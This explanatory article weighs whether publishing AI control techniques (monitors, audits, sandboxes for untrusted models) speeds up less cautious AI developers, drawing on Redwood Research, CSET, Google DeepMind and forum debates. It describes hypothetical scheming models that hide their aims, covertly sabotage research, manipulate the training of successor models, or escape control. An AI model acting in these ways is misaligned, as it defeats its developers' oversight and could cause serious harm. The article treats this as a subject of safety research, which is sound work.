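# Diffusion of published AI control techniques to less cautious developers

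## What AI control is and who counts as a less cautious developer

AI control is the set of safeguards that a developer puts around an AI system to prevent unacceptable harm even if the system intentionally tries to subvert them. According to CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023. The large companies came to the subject late. By CSET's account, none of the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 dealt with control. In June 2026 Google DeepMind brought out a full roadmap for controlling the AI agents at work inside Google, which Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, offered as a possible model for the wider industry. (An agent is a model that acts on its own, for instance by editing code or running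 experiments, where a chatbot only answers.)

Anyone can read a published technique, including a developer that takes more risks than its rivals. Such a developer might use the technique to prevent an accident it would otherwise have had. It might also use it to hand far more of its research to models it does not trust, and so move faster. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, and several of the terms they use need defining first.

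### Control and alignment

Alignment aims to produce a model that does not attempt harmful things, and developers pursue it mainly through training. Control is meant to prevent harm even if that training failed. A model is scheming if it hides its aims from its developer while working to gain power. According to Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a developer relying on alignment has to establish that its model is not scheming, while one relying on control has to establish only that a scheming model could not get past the safeguards. A developer that pursues both suffers a catastrophe from scheming only if both fail.

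Redwood Research points out that a company that takes security seriously treats its staff in much the same way. It limits the damage a disloyal employee can do, rather than trying to prove that every employee is loyal. CSET likens testing a model to running a background check on a new employee, which is worth doing but should not be the only precaution. *Why we're working on white box control*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines control as measures designed on the worst-case assumption that the system is not aligned.

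In monitoring, a second system, often an older and weaker model that the developer has reason to trust, reads what an agent does and flags or blocks suspicious actions. Auditing is slower and involves people or trusted models reviewing the records of a suspicious action and its surroundings to find out what happened. Sandboxing confines an agent to a closed-off computing environment, where a mistake or hostile act can do little damage because little of value is within reach. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, counted about 15 measures in the company's roadmap, which borrows heavily from the methods that companies already use against malicious insiders.

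Redwood Research does not expect control to hold for arbitrarily powerful systems. It proposes control for the first models useful enough to reduce the risk from their successors, mainly by speeding up safety research. John Wentworth criticizes this focus in *The Case Against AI Control Research* because he expects most of the danger to come from later, stronger systems.

### What "untrusted" means

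A model is untrusted if its developer cannot rule out that it would work against its instructions. The term describes the developer's knowledge rather than the model's motives, so an untrusted model may be entirely harmless.

The term is used this way because good behaviour in a test cannot settle whether a model is scheming. A scheming model would behave well in the test too. Short of a scientific breakthrough, Redwood Research knew of only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model was not capable enough to scheme plausibly, as it judged to be the case for GPT-4. It therefore proposed that developers treat a model as untrusted once the model passes suitable tests of capability, even if it has done nothing wrong.

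A developer's most useful models are generally the ones it has least reason to trust, and control is a way of getting work out of them anyway. At Google DeepMind, for example, a prototype monitor went through a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events came from agents misreading a request or being overeager to fulfil it, without hostile intent. This is weak evidence about models in general, since the flags don't include anything the monitor missed. But it does show that a developer can put effort into protection against a threat its model may not pose, and developers reluctant to make that effort will notice this.

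### Internal deployment and AI research

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, usually comes before any external release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe companies using their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release; Anthropic gave its own staff access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattack, at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders see little of this period. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the American and European rules of 2025 focus on systems offered to external users and leave gaps that could let internally deployed systems escape the intended oversight.

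*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company can use a model internally for many purposes, including AI research. Research matters most here because it produces the next model. A model that writes training code or runs experiments shortens the wait for its successor, which can then do more of the same work. Some writers cited in the paper fear that this loop could make capabilities grow explosively and leave people unable to understand or audit the systems involved. The argument about diffusion does not depend on such an outcome. If research by AI brings each generation forward by even a few months, a developer that can use its best models freely will get further and further ahead of one that holds them back.

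Research is also where a hostile model could do the most lasting damage. CSET gives the examples of an agent that uses the company's computers for unauthorised experiments and one that covertly manipulates the training of future agents so that they share its goals. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research claims in *Buck's Shortform* that most of the risk he works on comes from companies using AI internally to develop AI, assuming they make a reasonable effort at safety, perhaps equivalent to a tenth of their budget. This is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since agents doing research need access to the code, the computers and the training runs. The deployment that speeds up a developer's work the most therefore also exposes it to the most harm, and good control would let the developer gain more of that speed with less risk.

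### Being behind and being careless

A less cautious developer accepts more risk for speed than its more careful rivals, whether or not it is ahead in the race. People discussing AI races often confuse such developers with laggards, which are developers of any level of caution whose models are behind the most capable ones.

Position is easier to observe than caution, at least for publicly released models. To judge caution, an outsider has to ask about conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) draws on a questionnaire that asks companies whether external safety tests were complete before broad internal deployment, partly complete, or complete only afterwards. It also asks what level of safety testing a company requires before broad internal use, and "no formal requirements" is a possible answer. A weakness is that the companies report on themselves. *What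 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they apply, and how they govern that use.

Caution also comes in degrees. In Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, the most careful developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will allow this standard. The "rushed reasonable developer" is less careful, because it takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to be thorough. The "rushed unreasonable developer" is less careful still, being bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Either can be less cautious than its rivals, but the two would treat a published technique differently.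 Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a reasonable developer picks the measures that remove the most risk for the least lost work. A developer that acts only under pressure from regulators, staff or the public picks the measures that satisfy them, and these may be poor protection.

Position and caution together give four combinations.

- **A careful leader** has the best models and can spend part of its lead on safety. Control lets it use models it would otherwise have kept idle. Shlegeris thinks that safety planning dwells too much on this hopeful case.
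- **A careless leader** has the best models and the least patience with safeguards. Shlegeris finds this quite plausible, and suggests that responsible companies behind such a leader should perhaps put research that the leader can import ahead of reducing the risks from their own models.
- **A careful laggard** may use a published technique to catch up, but it keeps its own risks down as it does so. Any harm it adds comes mainly through rivals that hurry because it is gaining on them.
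- **A careless laggard** may use the technique to draw more research out of its untrusted models and close the gap. If the leader is careful, that eats into the time the leader was spending on safety.

The worry is that publishing control techniques will speed up careless developers, whether they are leaders or laggards. With a careless laggard, the main fear is that a more careful developer's lead will shrink. A careless leader that speeds up advances the frontier itself, with no more careful developer ahead of it. But a working safeguard would also do the most good at a careless leader, because its models are the most capable of causing harm. General advice to keep techniques away from careless developers would overlook that benefit. Real companies also don't divide neatly into leaders and laggards. Shlegeris considers it very likely that, if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same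 time, at least some of them will be careless.

### Publishing, adopting and applying well

Diffusion occurs when another developer starts using a published technique in its own work. Publication alone does not ensure adoption, and a developer that adopts a technique can still apply it badly.

Google DeepMind was still partway through implementing its own published roadmap. Google labelled the document version 0.1 and, Kahn reports, published it to help other laboratories. Four Flynn, the company's vice president for security and privacy, told him that a significant amount was "in place and underway" and that some of it was in production. A developer elsewhere would start with the roadmap but none of the systems needed to carry it out.

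A less cautious developer also has reasons to hesitate before adopting control techniques. CSET notes that safeguards add friction to daily research, monitoring models use computing power, and skilled people have to review what the monitors flag. Each of these is hard to justify in a race. Shlegeris pictures a careless company with ten worried employees, who might get 3% of its computing power and must not make anyone else's work harder. They could introduce only techniques that need little computing power and little effort from colleagues. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought even this was too hopeful. He put the share of computing power closer to 0.3% and argued that almost no useful technique leaves other people's work undisturbed, though he allowed that monitoring internal agents after the fact might be unobtrusive enough to be feasible. If he is right, a careless developer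 will adopt only a narrow selection of the techniques others publish.

How well a developer applies a technique can be partly measured. Shah and Flynn name three quantities for monitoring: coverage (the fraction of the agents' traffic that the monitors see), recall (the fraction of misaligned behaviour that they catch), and the time the company takes to respond. In a hypothetical example, two companies install the same monitor, which catches 80% of the misbehaviour it sees. One company runs it on 95% of its agents' work and the other on 40%. If misbehaviour is equally common throughout, the first company catches 76% of it (0.95 × 0.80) and the second 32%, though both could truthfully claim to have adopted the published method.

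Redwood Research says that evaluating control properly also requires competent, well-resourced people with strong backing inside the company. It estimates that when an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the real chance is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may have failed. These figures are rough guesses by people who favour control. A developer that takes the evaluation's result at face value will believe it is much safer than it is.

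### More use against safer use

Publishing control techniques may lead a less cautious developer to use untrusted models more, because it now feels able to, but may also make each use safer by adding safeguards. As a first approximation, the expected harm from its models' actions is the number of risky tasks it gives them multiplied by the chance of serious harm per task. If a published technique halves that chance and the developer triples the number of tasks, expected harm rises by half. If the number of tasks grows by only a fifth, expected harm falls by 40%. This calculation leaves out the effects of faster development, which brings the next model sooner and may lead rivals to cut corners to keep up. Someone who fears racing above all can therefore oppose publication even when the calculation shows that expected harm falls.

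Each effect should be measured against what would have happened had the technique not been published, rather than against the developer's situation before publication, because much else changes over the same period. A developer that would have used its untrusted models anyway gains protection from a published technique but little extra speed, while one that would have held them back may gain a good deal of speed. Some developers would have learned the method without any paper. Redwood Research observes that capability advances pass between AI companies through products, new hires, casual conversation and hacking. There is no obvious reason safeguards could not spread by at least some of the same routes.

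BlueDot Impact's *AI control* points out that one company's safeguards do not stop another from building an equally powerful model without any. Control therefore reduces the overall danger much less if some leading developers go without it, which is a reason to want the techniques to spread. However, *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in alignment, and the same idea applies to control. A system can become safe enough that its developer gains by deploying it while remaining too dangerous for the deployment to benefit society, because other people bear part of the harm. A half-applied control technique could lead a careless developer to deploy a system it had held back out of fear for its own business, though applying the technique thoroughly could make the system safe enough for its deployment to benefit society.

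## The argument that publication speeds up less cautious developers

The worry that publication speeds up less cautious developers rests on five premises:

1. Distrust limits how far a developer uses its strongest models for AI research.
2. Control lifts that limit at a cost the developer can bear.
3. A less cautious developer can copy control techniques once someone has published them.
4. It would spend what it gains on speed.
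5. Its speed would press other developers to hurry.

All five are matters of degree. If a developer distrusts its best models too much to use them for a tenth of its research, and a published technique lets it use them for half of that tenth, the technique affects only a twentieth of the research. The acceleration can therefore be small even if the argument is sound.

### How well the premises hold up

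People disagree about whether distrust holds developers back. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that some unsolved safety problems do hold them back. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and thinks they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while such a problem looks unsolved. Solving it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure problems that leaders overlook. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable. The post discusses safety research in general, but its reasoning fits control well. Executives can easily grasp the danger of a model that might sabotage the company's code, and a published safeguard looks like a solution.

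Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". That comment predates 2026, when some developers did pause work over safety. Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, is also pessimistic. He expects AI companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and the evidence of misalignment to be confusing enough for them to explain part of it away. His forecast is a guess, but if he is right, distrust restrains careless companies much less than the argument requires.

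Where distrust of its AIs does restrain a developer, control could plausibly let it use them more without slowing its work too much. Redwood Research thinks that developers need no fundamental breakthroughs to control the first AIs useful enough to transform research. Control could still slow a developer down, say by 20% across all its staff and computing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, Shlegeris imagined a company with perhaps 100,000 AIs doing almost all the work of its human researchers, each running about 15 times as fast as a person. That is the raw working time of 1.5 million people. A developer that had kept such a workforce idle out of fear would gladly accept a 20% slowdown to use it.

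*Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* expresses doubt that a developer can gain much confidence in its safeguards, because it is hard to know whether the developer has tested them thoroughly enough, especially against something as vague as research sabotage. A careful developer that shares this doubt will keep its limits in place, but a less cautious one will settle for weaker evidence. Published techniques of uncertain quality might therefore lead less cautious developers to relax their limits while careful ones are still waiting for proof.

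Copying has obstacles, but some researchers design control techniques so that careless companies can use them. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris says he has become keener on techniques that leave most of the complexity to a single team, so that nobody else in the company has to change how they work. He has also favoured control because outsiders can check it more robustly than they can check alignment, which helps when a company is not sincerely trying to make its safeguards work. The qualities that make a technique most useful at a careless developer also make it easier for that developer to adopt.

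*How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* asks why the capabilities a developer gains wouldn't shorten the time to powerful AI more than they sped up safety research. It adds that the people with the earliest access would have strong local incentives to resist a coordinated slowdown. Redwood Research's partial answer is that if each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the one before, anything that makes the developer more powerful also makes it willing to spend more on safety. In practice the effect is weaker, because capability advances leak to rivals. The answer also assumes a reasonable developer. One that cares little about misalignment has less reason to turn extra capability into extra safety, so the premise about speed is most secure for the less cautious developers the argument concerns.

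The last premise, about pressure on rivals, depends partly on what rivals can see. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* found it very hard to imagine an AI company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, and perhaps even to a responsible one, partly because companies keep some important information private and can't easily tell how far ahead another is. Rivals may therefore not notice faster research inside a company until it releases a new model. They may also hurry because they suspect a competitor has sped up, in which case a published control technique could add to the pressure before it has sped up anyone's research.

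Weak control can also add to the pressure to race. In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris raised the possibility that escaped, scheming AIs might force developers to build uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that they would otherwise not have built. Another commenter worried that an escaped model could reach someone who would use it to start a race with the United States. A fair estimate of how much racing publication causes has to subtract the racing that such escapes would have caused.

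### The exchange under Wentworth's post

The most direct debate about acceleration took place in the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which John Wentworth posted in January 2025. Wentworth's own objection was that control is mostly irrelevant. In the scenario he considers typical, a company builds an AI that can dramatically speed up research and asks it how to align superintelligence. Without intending to deceive, the AI gives an answer that looks right but is wrong. The company believes the answer, builds the stronger system and loses control of it. Control would not help in this scenario because no scheming is involved.

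Shlegeris replied that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good", and that Wentworth had given no convincing reason to keep control work below, say, 20% of safety research. He also said that getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming against their developer is a control problem, and that his group hoped to do more on it.

A commenter objected to this last ambition, arguing that people would use such techniques to speed up the building of superintelligence at least as much as alignment research, so they would not help alignment research finish in time. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years at the present pace and superintelligence needs five. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes five years and superintelligence two and a half, so superintelligence still comes first. In this example, the order changes only if the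 techniques speed up alignment more than twice as much as they speed up work on superintelligence, and the commenter saw no reason to expect that.

Shlegeris replied that this was a pretty general counterargument to any measure that gives AI developers more options during the early period of very rapid progress, "which isn't to say that it's wrong". Anyone who rejects control for this reason should be equally suspicious of other work that makes advanced models more usable, including a good deal of alignment research. Someone who wants AI development to slow down could accept this and oppose all such work.

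Shlegeris also thought it a pretty good bet to develop methods that improve the safety-usefulness trade-off, so that a developer gives up less useful work for a given reduction in risk. He thought this held in all of the situations he had described elsewhere, which range from careful developers to careless ones. Whether he is right depends on what a developer holds fixed when the trade-off improves. A developer that will sacrifice at most a tenth of its output for safety gets more safety for the same tenth and does not speed up. If a developer instead accepts a fixed level of risk, it can reach that level with a smaller sacrifice, so it speeds up and stays as dangerous as before, a response economists call risk compensation. Redwood Research describes a company that holds the sacrifice fixed, where worried employees win concessions up to a fixed total burden on the company. Shlegeris did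 not estimate in his comment how common such companies are, so the objection still applies to companies that hold risk fixed.

The objector worried most that scheming by early AIs might be an obvious obstacle to using them for research. Removing the obstacle would then make smarter AIs more profitable and so strengthen the incentive to build them. He saw this as a problem for most alignment plans that do not include a pause at some point. Shlegeris answered that control was not meant to be a complete plan, and that getting research out of models assumed not to be scheming was not a control problem at all. On that view, the objection to control does not cover methods that only make honest models better researchers. But the reply does not address the case the objector described, in which the models are scheming and everyone knows it.

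In another exchange, a critic argued that, unless developers agreed to a pause, using controlled AIs for alignment would only keep alignment research from falling behind even faster, as it would if capabilities researchers adopted AIs that make science ten times faster and alignment researchers did not. Preventing that is a real benefit, though a smaller one than control's supporters hope for. A defender asked whether the situation would not be worse without control, if those AIs could deceive their users with impunity. Shlegeris or a colleague pointed out that they had also told developers, in their published case for control, to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI. But a careless developer can use the published technique and ignore that advice.

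### Would scheming models sabotage safety work most?

One commenter suggested that control might favour safety. If scheming AIs would by default hold back more on safety research than on capabilities research, preventing this would mainly benefit safety research. Another person was not persuaded, replying that a scheming model could have its own reasons to slow down capabilities research. Future superintelligences seemed to this person as likely to wipe out earlier, weaker AIs as to wipe out humanity, unless the earlier AIs could align them or bargain with them. This person could imagine scenarios of both kinds and saw no sign that one kind was more probable.

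Another contributor to the discussion noted that capabilities research may be harder to sabotage because its results are easier to measure. Even a model equally hostile to safety and capabilities research could do more undetected sabotage in safety research, so effective control should recover more useful work there. However, developers would also find it hardest to tell whether control was working in safety research. The suggestion that control favours safety therefore has some support, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence about how large the difference would be.

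A commenter in the debate applied invented numbers to Wentworth's two-stage picture, with a 10% chance of disaster from early AI and a 99% chance from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter supposed that another billion dollars for control would halve the early risk to 5%, raising survival to 0.95%, while a billion for alignment would cut the later risk to 98%, raising survival to 1.8%. On these figures, alignment is the better use of the money, but both are worth funding.

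This calculation leaves out speed. Suppose control also leads developers to reach superintelligence sooner and less prepared. The gain from control disappears if the chance of surviving the later stage falls by a little over 5% of its value, such as from 1% to just under 0.95%, or from 50% to about 47%. Nobody can estimate the later risk to within a few percentage points, so we cannot use the model to determine whether control is worth its effect on speed. It does show that even a modest acceleration could matter, provided that less time means less preparation.

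Eight months after his post, Wentworth said that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expected scheming by early AIs to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite.

### Permission and recovered output

A published technique can speed up AI research in two ways. It can let a developer use a model that it would otherwise have held back (permission), and it can reduce how much a model already in use sabotages the developer's work (recovered output). The disagreement between Wentworth and Shlegeris is relevant to only one of these.

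Recovered output requires a model that really is working against its developer, so there will be little of it if Wentworth is right that early scheming will be rare or easy to fix. Permission matters even when the model is harmless, because a developer may hold a model back on suspicion alone, and a safeguard then lets it use all the work the model could have been doing. Someone who thinks early AIs will be harmless should therefore worry less about recovered output, but has no reason to worry less about permission.

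One commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* claimed that work on scheming models advances superintelligence research only to the extent that the models would have tried to sabotage it. This is a fair account of the output that control techniques recover from sabotage, but it omits the output developers gain when these techniques let them use a model they would otherwise have kept away from research. Without the techniques, that model would have contributed nothing to the research, whether or not it would have tried to sabotage it.

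The two routes also differ in how well the safeguard has to work. Output is recovered only if the safeguard actually prevents sabotage, but permission requires only that the developer believe in it. Until something goes wrong, a poor safeguard can provide as much permission as a good one. So a flawed technique may speed up a careless developer just as much as a sound one would, while providing little protection.

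In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris said that he and his colleagues had mostly studied how to keep scheming AIs from causing concentrated catastrophes, because that problem was technically simpler. Safeguards against an escape or a takeover of the company's computers mainly reassure a developer that is afraid to switch a model on. They do much less to improve the research of a model that is quietly doing bad work. If the group also succeeds in getting useful research out of scheming AIs, the output recovered from them will become more important.

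### Four imagined developers

Four simple cases cover most of what a developer might have done without the published technique:

- **The undeterred developer** uses its strongest model for everything, with or without safeguards.
- **The conditional developer** uses the model only if it has safeguards it believes in.
- **The restrictive developer** uses the model for some tasks and keeps it away from the riskier ones.
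- **The refusing developer** will not use an untrusted model for research in any circumstances.

This comparison uses invented numbers. A developer that uses the untrusted model for everything gets 100 units of research a month, and one that uses only older models it trusts gets 40. Safeguards reduce the untrusted model's output by a tenth. The restrictive developer gives half of its work to the untrusted model and the rest to older models. In the harmful case, the untrusted model secretly ruins 30% of the research it does, and safeguards cut this to 10%. The table shows monthly output without and with the published technique, assuming that every developer except the refusing one adopts it.

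| Developer | Harmless model | Sabotaging model |
|---|---|---|
| Undeterred | 100 → 90 (−10) | 70 → 81 (+11) |
| Conditional | 40 → 90 (+50) | 40 → 81 (+41) |
| Restrictive, then lifts its restrictions | 70 → 90 (+20) | 55 → 81 (+26) |
| Restrictive, and stays so | 70 → 65 (−5) | 55 → 60.5 (+5.5) |
| Refusing | 40 → 40 (0) | 40 → 40 (0) |

The undeterred developer would use the model for everything with or without the technique, so publication doesn't lead it to use the model more. If it adopts the technique and the model is harmless, the safeguards only slow it down. The technique speeds it up only by recovering research the model would have ruined, and with the overhead assumed here, only if the model was ruining more than about 14% of its research. The safeguards also make its models' actions less dangerous. If the developer ignores the technique, nothing changes. Publication is therefore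 either harmless or helpful in this case, unless the recovered research does more damage by hastening the next model than the safeguards prevent.

The argument fits only the conditional developer, which more than doubles its output even if the model has never done anything wrong. The risk from the model's actions also rises, from nothing to whatever the safeguards fail to prevent. Whether the overall result is bad depends on how the developer uses the extra research. A careful leader could use it for safety work, while a developer in a hurry would probably build the next model sooner. The gain may also be temporary. If the developer would have worked out its own safeguards eight months later, publication gives it eight months of extra output, plus any lead it builds in that time.

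For a developer that bars its models from riskier tasks, the effect of published control techniques depends on whether it starts allowing those tasks. If it only adds safeguards to the tasks it already allows, its models' actions become safer and its speed changes little. If it also allows the riskier tasks, it speeds up considerably, and its total risk may rise or fall, depending on how much danger the safeguards leave in the new tasks and how much they remove from the old ones.

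Publication has no direct effect on the refusing developer. It may still fall behind if its rivals speed up, and if it falls far enough behind, it may stop refusing. If it then becomes conditional, the published techniques will already be available to it.

These cases expose a tension between two of the premises, because the argument needs a developer cautious enough for distrust to hold it back but hurried enough to move faster once distrust no longer does. It therefore applies best to developers between the most reckless, whom distrust doesn't slow, and the most careful, who wouldn't use the chance to speed up. The rushed but reasonable developer that Shlegeris describes could easily be one of them. The company he describes with ten worried employees looks closer to a developer that distrust doesn't slow. Its safeguards come from a few staff who must make it easier for the company to tolerate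 their work than to fire them, and the company doesn't wait for their approval before using the models.

A real company may also belong to different types for different tasks. It might readily let an untrusted model write ordinary code but refuse to let the same model run a large training job unsupervised. Publication would then make the company no more willing to use the model for coding, but might make it much more willing to let the model run the training job.

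Law could change a developer's type as well. Redwood Research notes that governments might require specific countermeasures. If a government demanded safeguards before internal use, an undeterred developer would have to behave like a conditional one, and published safeguards would let it proceed sooner by helping it comply. With the harmless model in the table, its output would fall from 100 to 40 while it had no acceptable safeguards and recover to 90 once it adopted the published ones. It would still be slower than before the law, and its models would be under control.

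## When better safeguards lead to more risk-taking

Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safeguard protects them, is familiar from seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, notes that it usually reduces a safety technology's benefit without eliminating it. The group thinks AI may be a harder case because companies also take risks to beat their rivals.

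### The break-even point for one developer

Suppose a developer gives an untrusted model 1,000 risky tasks a month, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. The developer can expect one serious harm about every eight years. If it adopts a published safeguard that halves the risk per task and still assigns 1,000 tasks a month, it can expect one about every 17 years. If it instead assigns 2,000 tasks a month, it can expect serious harm as often as before it adopted the safeguard, and with more than 2,000, more often.

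If a safeguard removes a share r of the risk per task, use has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r) to cancel the benefit. This factor rises steeply as the safeguard improves.

| Risk removed per task | Growth in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

A developer might well double its use of a model, but few could increase it 20-fold before running out of computing power or worthwhile tasks. Risk compensation is therefore most likely to outweigh a safeguard's benefit when the safeguard is weak.

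How much use grows depends on how quickly extra tasks lose their value. A developer that weighs its gains against its own expected losses will add tasks until one more is worth only as much as the risk it carries. If the risk per task halves, the developer will add tasks until the value of one more has also halved. If that value halves each time the number of tasks doubles, use doubles and expected harm stays the same. If the value falls to a quarter with each doubling, use grows by about 41% and expected harm falls by about 29%. If the value falls by only about 29% with each doubling, use quadruples and expected harm doubles.

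AI research could resemble any of these cases. If extra agents compete for the same computers, the value of adding more falls quickly, which would keep compensation modest. If the agents also find ways to make research cheaper, that value may stay high for much longer.

All of this assumes that the developer knows how good its safeguard is. In the earlier example, two companies install the same monitor, which catches 80% of the misbehaviour it sees, but the first runs it on 95% of its agents' work and the second on 40%. Suppose both believe they have removed 80% of the risk and quadruple their use, which looks safe because they would have to increase use fivefold to return to the original expected harm. If the monitor prevents all the harm it catches, expected harm is 96% of its original level at the first company and 272% at the second.

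The added tasks may also be more dangerous than the old ones. The developer in the first example might keep its 1,000 tasks at the halved risk and add 100 unsupervised training jobs, each with one chance in 10,000 of serious harm even under the new safeguard. Its use would then grow by a tenth, but its expected harm would rise by half. Measuring risk compensation therefore requires knowing what the extra tasks are, as well as how many there are.

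Safeguards can weaken over time too. A commenter on the Redwood Research account of the safety-usefulness trade-off worried that as models get better at hacking, they could erase many of the gains from control techniques that take little effort. If a developer triples its AI use with a safeguard that removes 80% of the risk, its expected harm is 60% of the original level. If the safeguard later removes only half the risk, expected harm rises to 150% of the original level unless the developer cuts back, and by then it may have come to depend on the extra work.

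### The rushed reasonable developer

Extra risk-taking isn't always a mistake. Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, describes a "rushed reasonable developer" that shares the beliefs and values of someone worried about safety, but circumstances force it to build and deploy AI anyway. In his example, the developer has a competitor one year behind and thinks it would be disastrous to let it catch up. The developer faces both what he calls action risk, the chance that its own misaligned AIs cause a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the chance that other people cause one.

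In an invented example, such a developer starts with a 10% action risk and a 20% inaction risk. If it adopts the safeguard and keeps its present pace, action risk falls to 5% and inaction risk stays at 20%. If it instead uses its models more and builds a longer lead, action risk falls only to 9%, but inaction risk falls to 12%. The total risk, approximated as the sum of the two, falls from 30% to 25% at the old pace and to 21% at the faster one. A reasonable developer would speed up, even though this gives up most of the safeguard's reduction in action risk.

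But a competitor can read the same paper. If both developers adopt the safeguard and speed up, neither gains a lead, so inaction risk stays at 20% and each faces a total risk of 29%. Both would have been better off at their old pace, with a total of 25%. Each may have reasoned well about its own position, but neither can count on the other to hold back. For a rushed developer, much of the value of a control technique therefore depends on who else has it.

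Shlegeris adds that better evidence about which dangers are real would improve the developer's choices. A developer that learned its models were more likely to be scheming could accept more inaction risk and slow down. Publishing evidence of danger differs from publishing a safeguard because the evidence gives a reasonable developer grounds for more caution as well as less.

Shlegeris thinks the safety-usefulness model fails for companies that choose safeguards mainly to satisfy employees, assessors or lawmakers whose beliefs or priorities differ from the company's. A company that answers to outside risk assessors will focus on whatever the assessors can justify to their own audience. Lawmakers who require particular measures have to choose them in advance, partly based on how easily outsiders can verify them, and companies will lobby to change them. Shlegeris thinks such situations are plausibly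 more important than a direct compromise with safety-minded staff.

In these situations, a company's willingness to use its models depends on whether other people are satisfied, which may have little to do with the actual risk. If a well-known published technique persuades assessors to drop their objections, the company can use its models much more while gaining little protection.

Shlegeris thinks a legal ceiling on the yearly risk of AI takeover would restore efficient choices, but he considers such a law very unlikely because governments that believed the true level of risk would do something much more drastic. A ceiling would also encourage complete risk compensation, since companies could respond to every improvement in safeguards by using AI more.

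### A model of two racing states

Rivalry complicates the calculation because each side's best choice depends on what the other does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that could bring disaster on both.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so the state that is behind can catch up or overtake the other. Each state sees both levels and decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait and, if it deploys, how powerful a version to use. A state at level 2 can deploy fully, using the most powerful version it knows how to build, or partially, using a weaker version it understands better. A state at level 1 can only deploy fully or wait.

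A full deployment is more likely than a partial one to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster. The state that deploys the more powerful version gets the first attempt, and its rival gets a turn only if that attempt fails without causing a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Each state therefore has a reason to wait until it knows more, but its rival may win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

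If there is a disaster, both states receive −1. Otherwise the winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is the enmity between them. Enmity is between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues then look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither state could do better by changing only its own strategy. When there are several, they report the one with the least risk. The real outcome could be worse if the states failed to coordinate on that equilibrium.

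### When a safer technology makes the race more dangerous

In Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity example, enmity is 0.3 and a state below level 3 has a 25% chance in each period of learning enough to move up. The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. A partial deployment has a 5% chance of causing disaster. The chance of disaster per full deployment varies, and better safeguards would reduce it.

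Below about 17%, both states always deploy fully. Above about 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader deploys partially and the laggard holds back, because the only version available to the laggard is now too dangerous to be worth the risk. Both still deploy fully if the laggard catches up. Above about 20%, both deploy only partially if the laggard catches up. This gives the leader less to fear from being caught, so it can wait too.

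The table gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, calculated from the example's settings. Full deployment gets safer from the top row to the bottom.

| Risk per full deployment | Leader | Laggard | If they draw level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | waits | waits | both deploy partially | about 4% |
| 19% | deploys partially | waits | both deploy fully | about 10% |
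| 16% | deploys fully | deploys fully | both deploy fully | about 17% |
| 8% | deploys fully | deploys fully | both deploy fully | about 9% |

A safeguard that cuts the risk of a full deployment from 22% to 16% raises the overall risk from about 4% to about 17%, because both states start making full deployments that they had avoided. Once both are deploying fully at every stage, they have no bolder option left, and further safety gains reduce the overall risk. But the gains have to be large to make up for the lost caution. If the risk per full deployment starts at 19%, it has to fall below about 9% before the race is safer than it was at the start.

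When the rivals are more hostile, with enmity at 0.6 and the other settings unchanged, both states deploy fully as long as the risk per full deployment is below about 30%. They hate losing enough to take the gamble. The same improvement from 22% to 16% therefore changes neither state's behaviour, and the overall risk falls from about 24% to about 17%. Enmity never makes the race itself safer in this model, but high enmity makes safety gains more likely to help, because the states are already taking risks they would otherwise take only with a safer technology.

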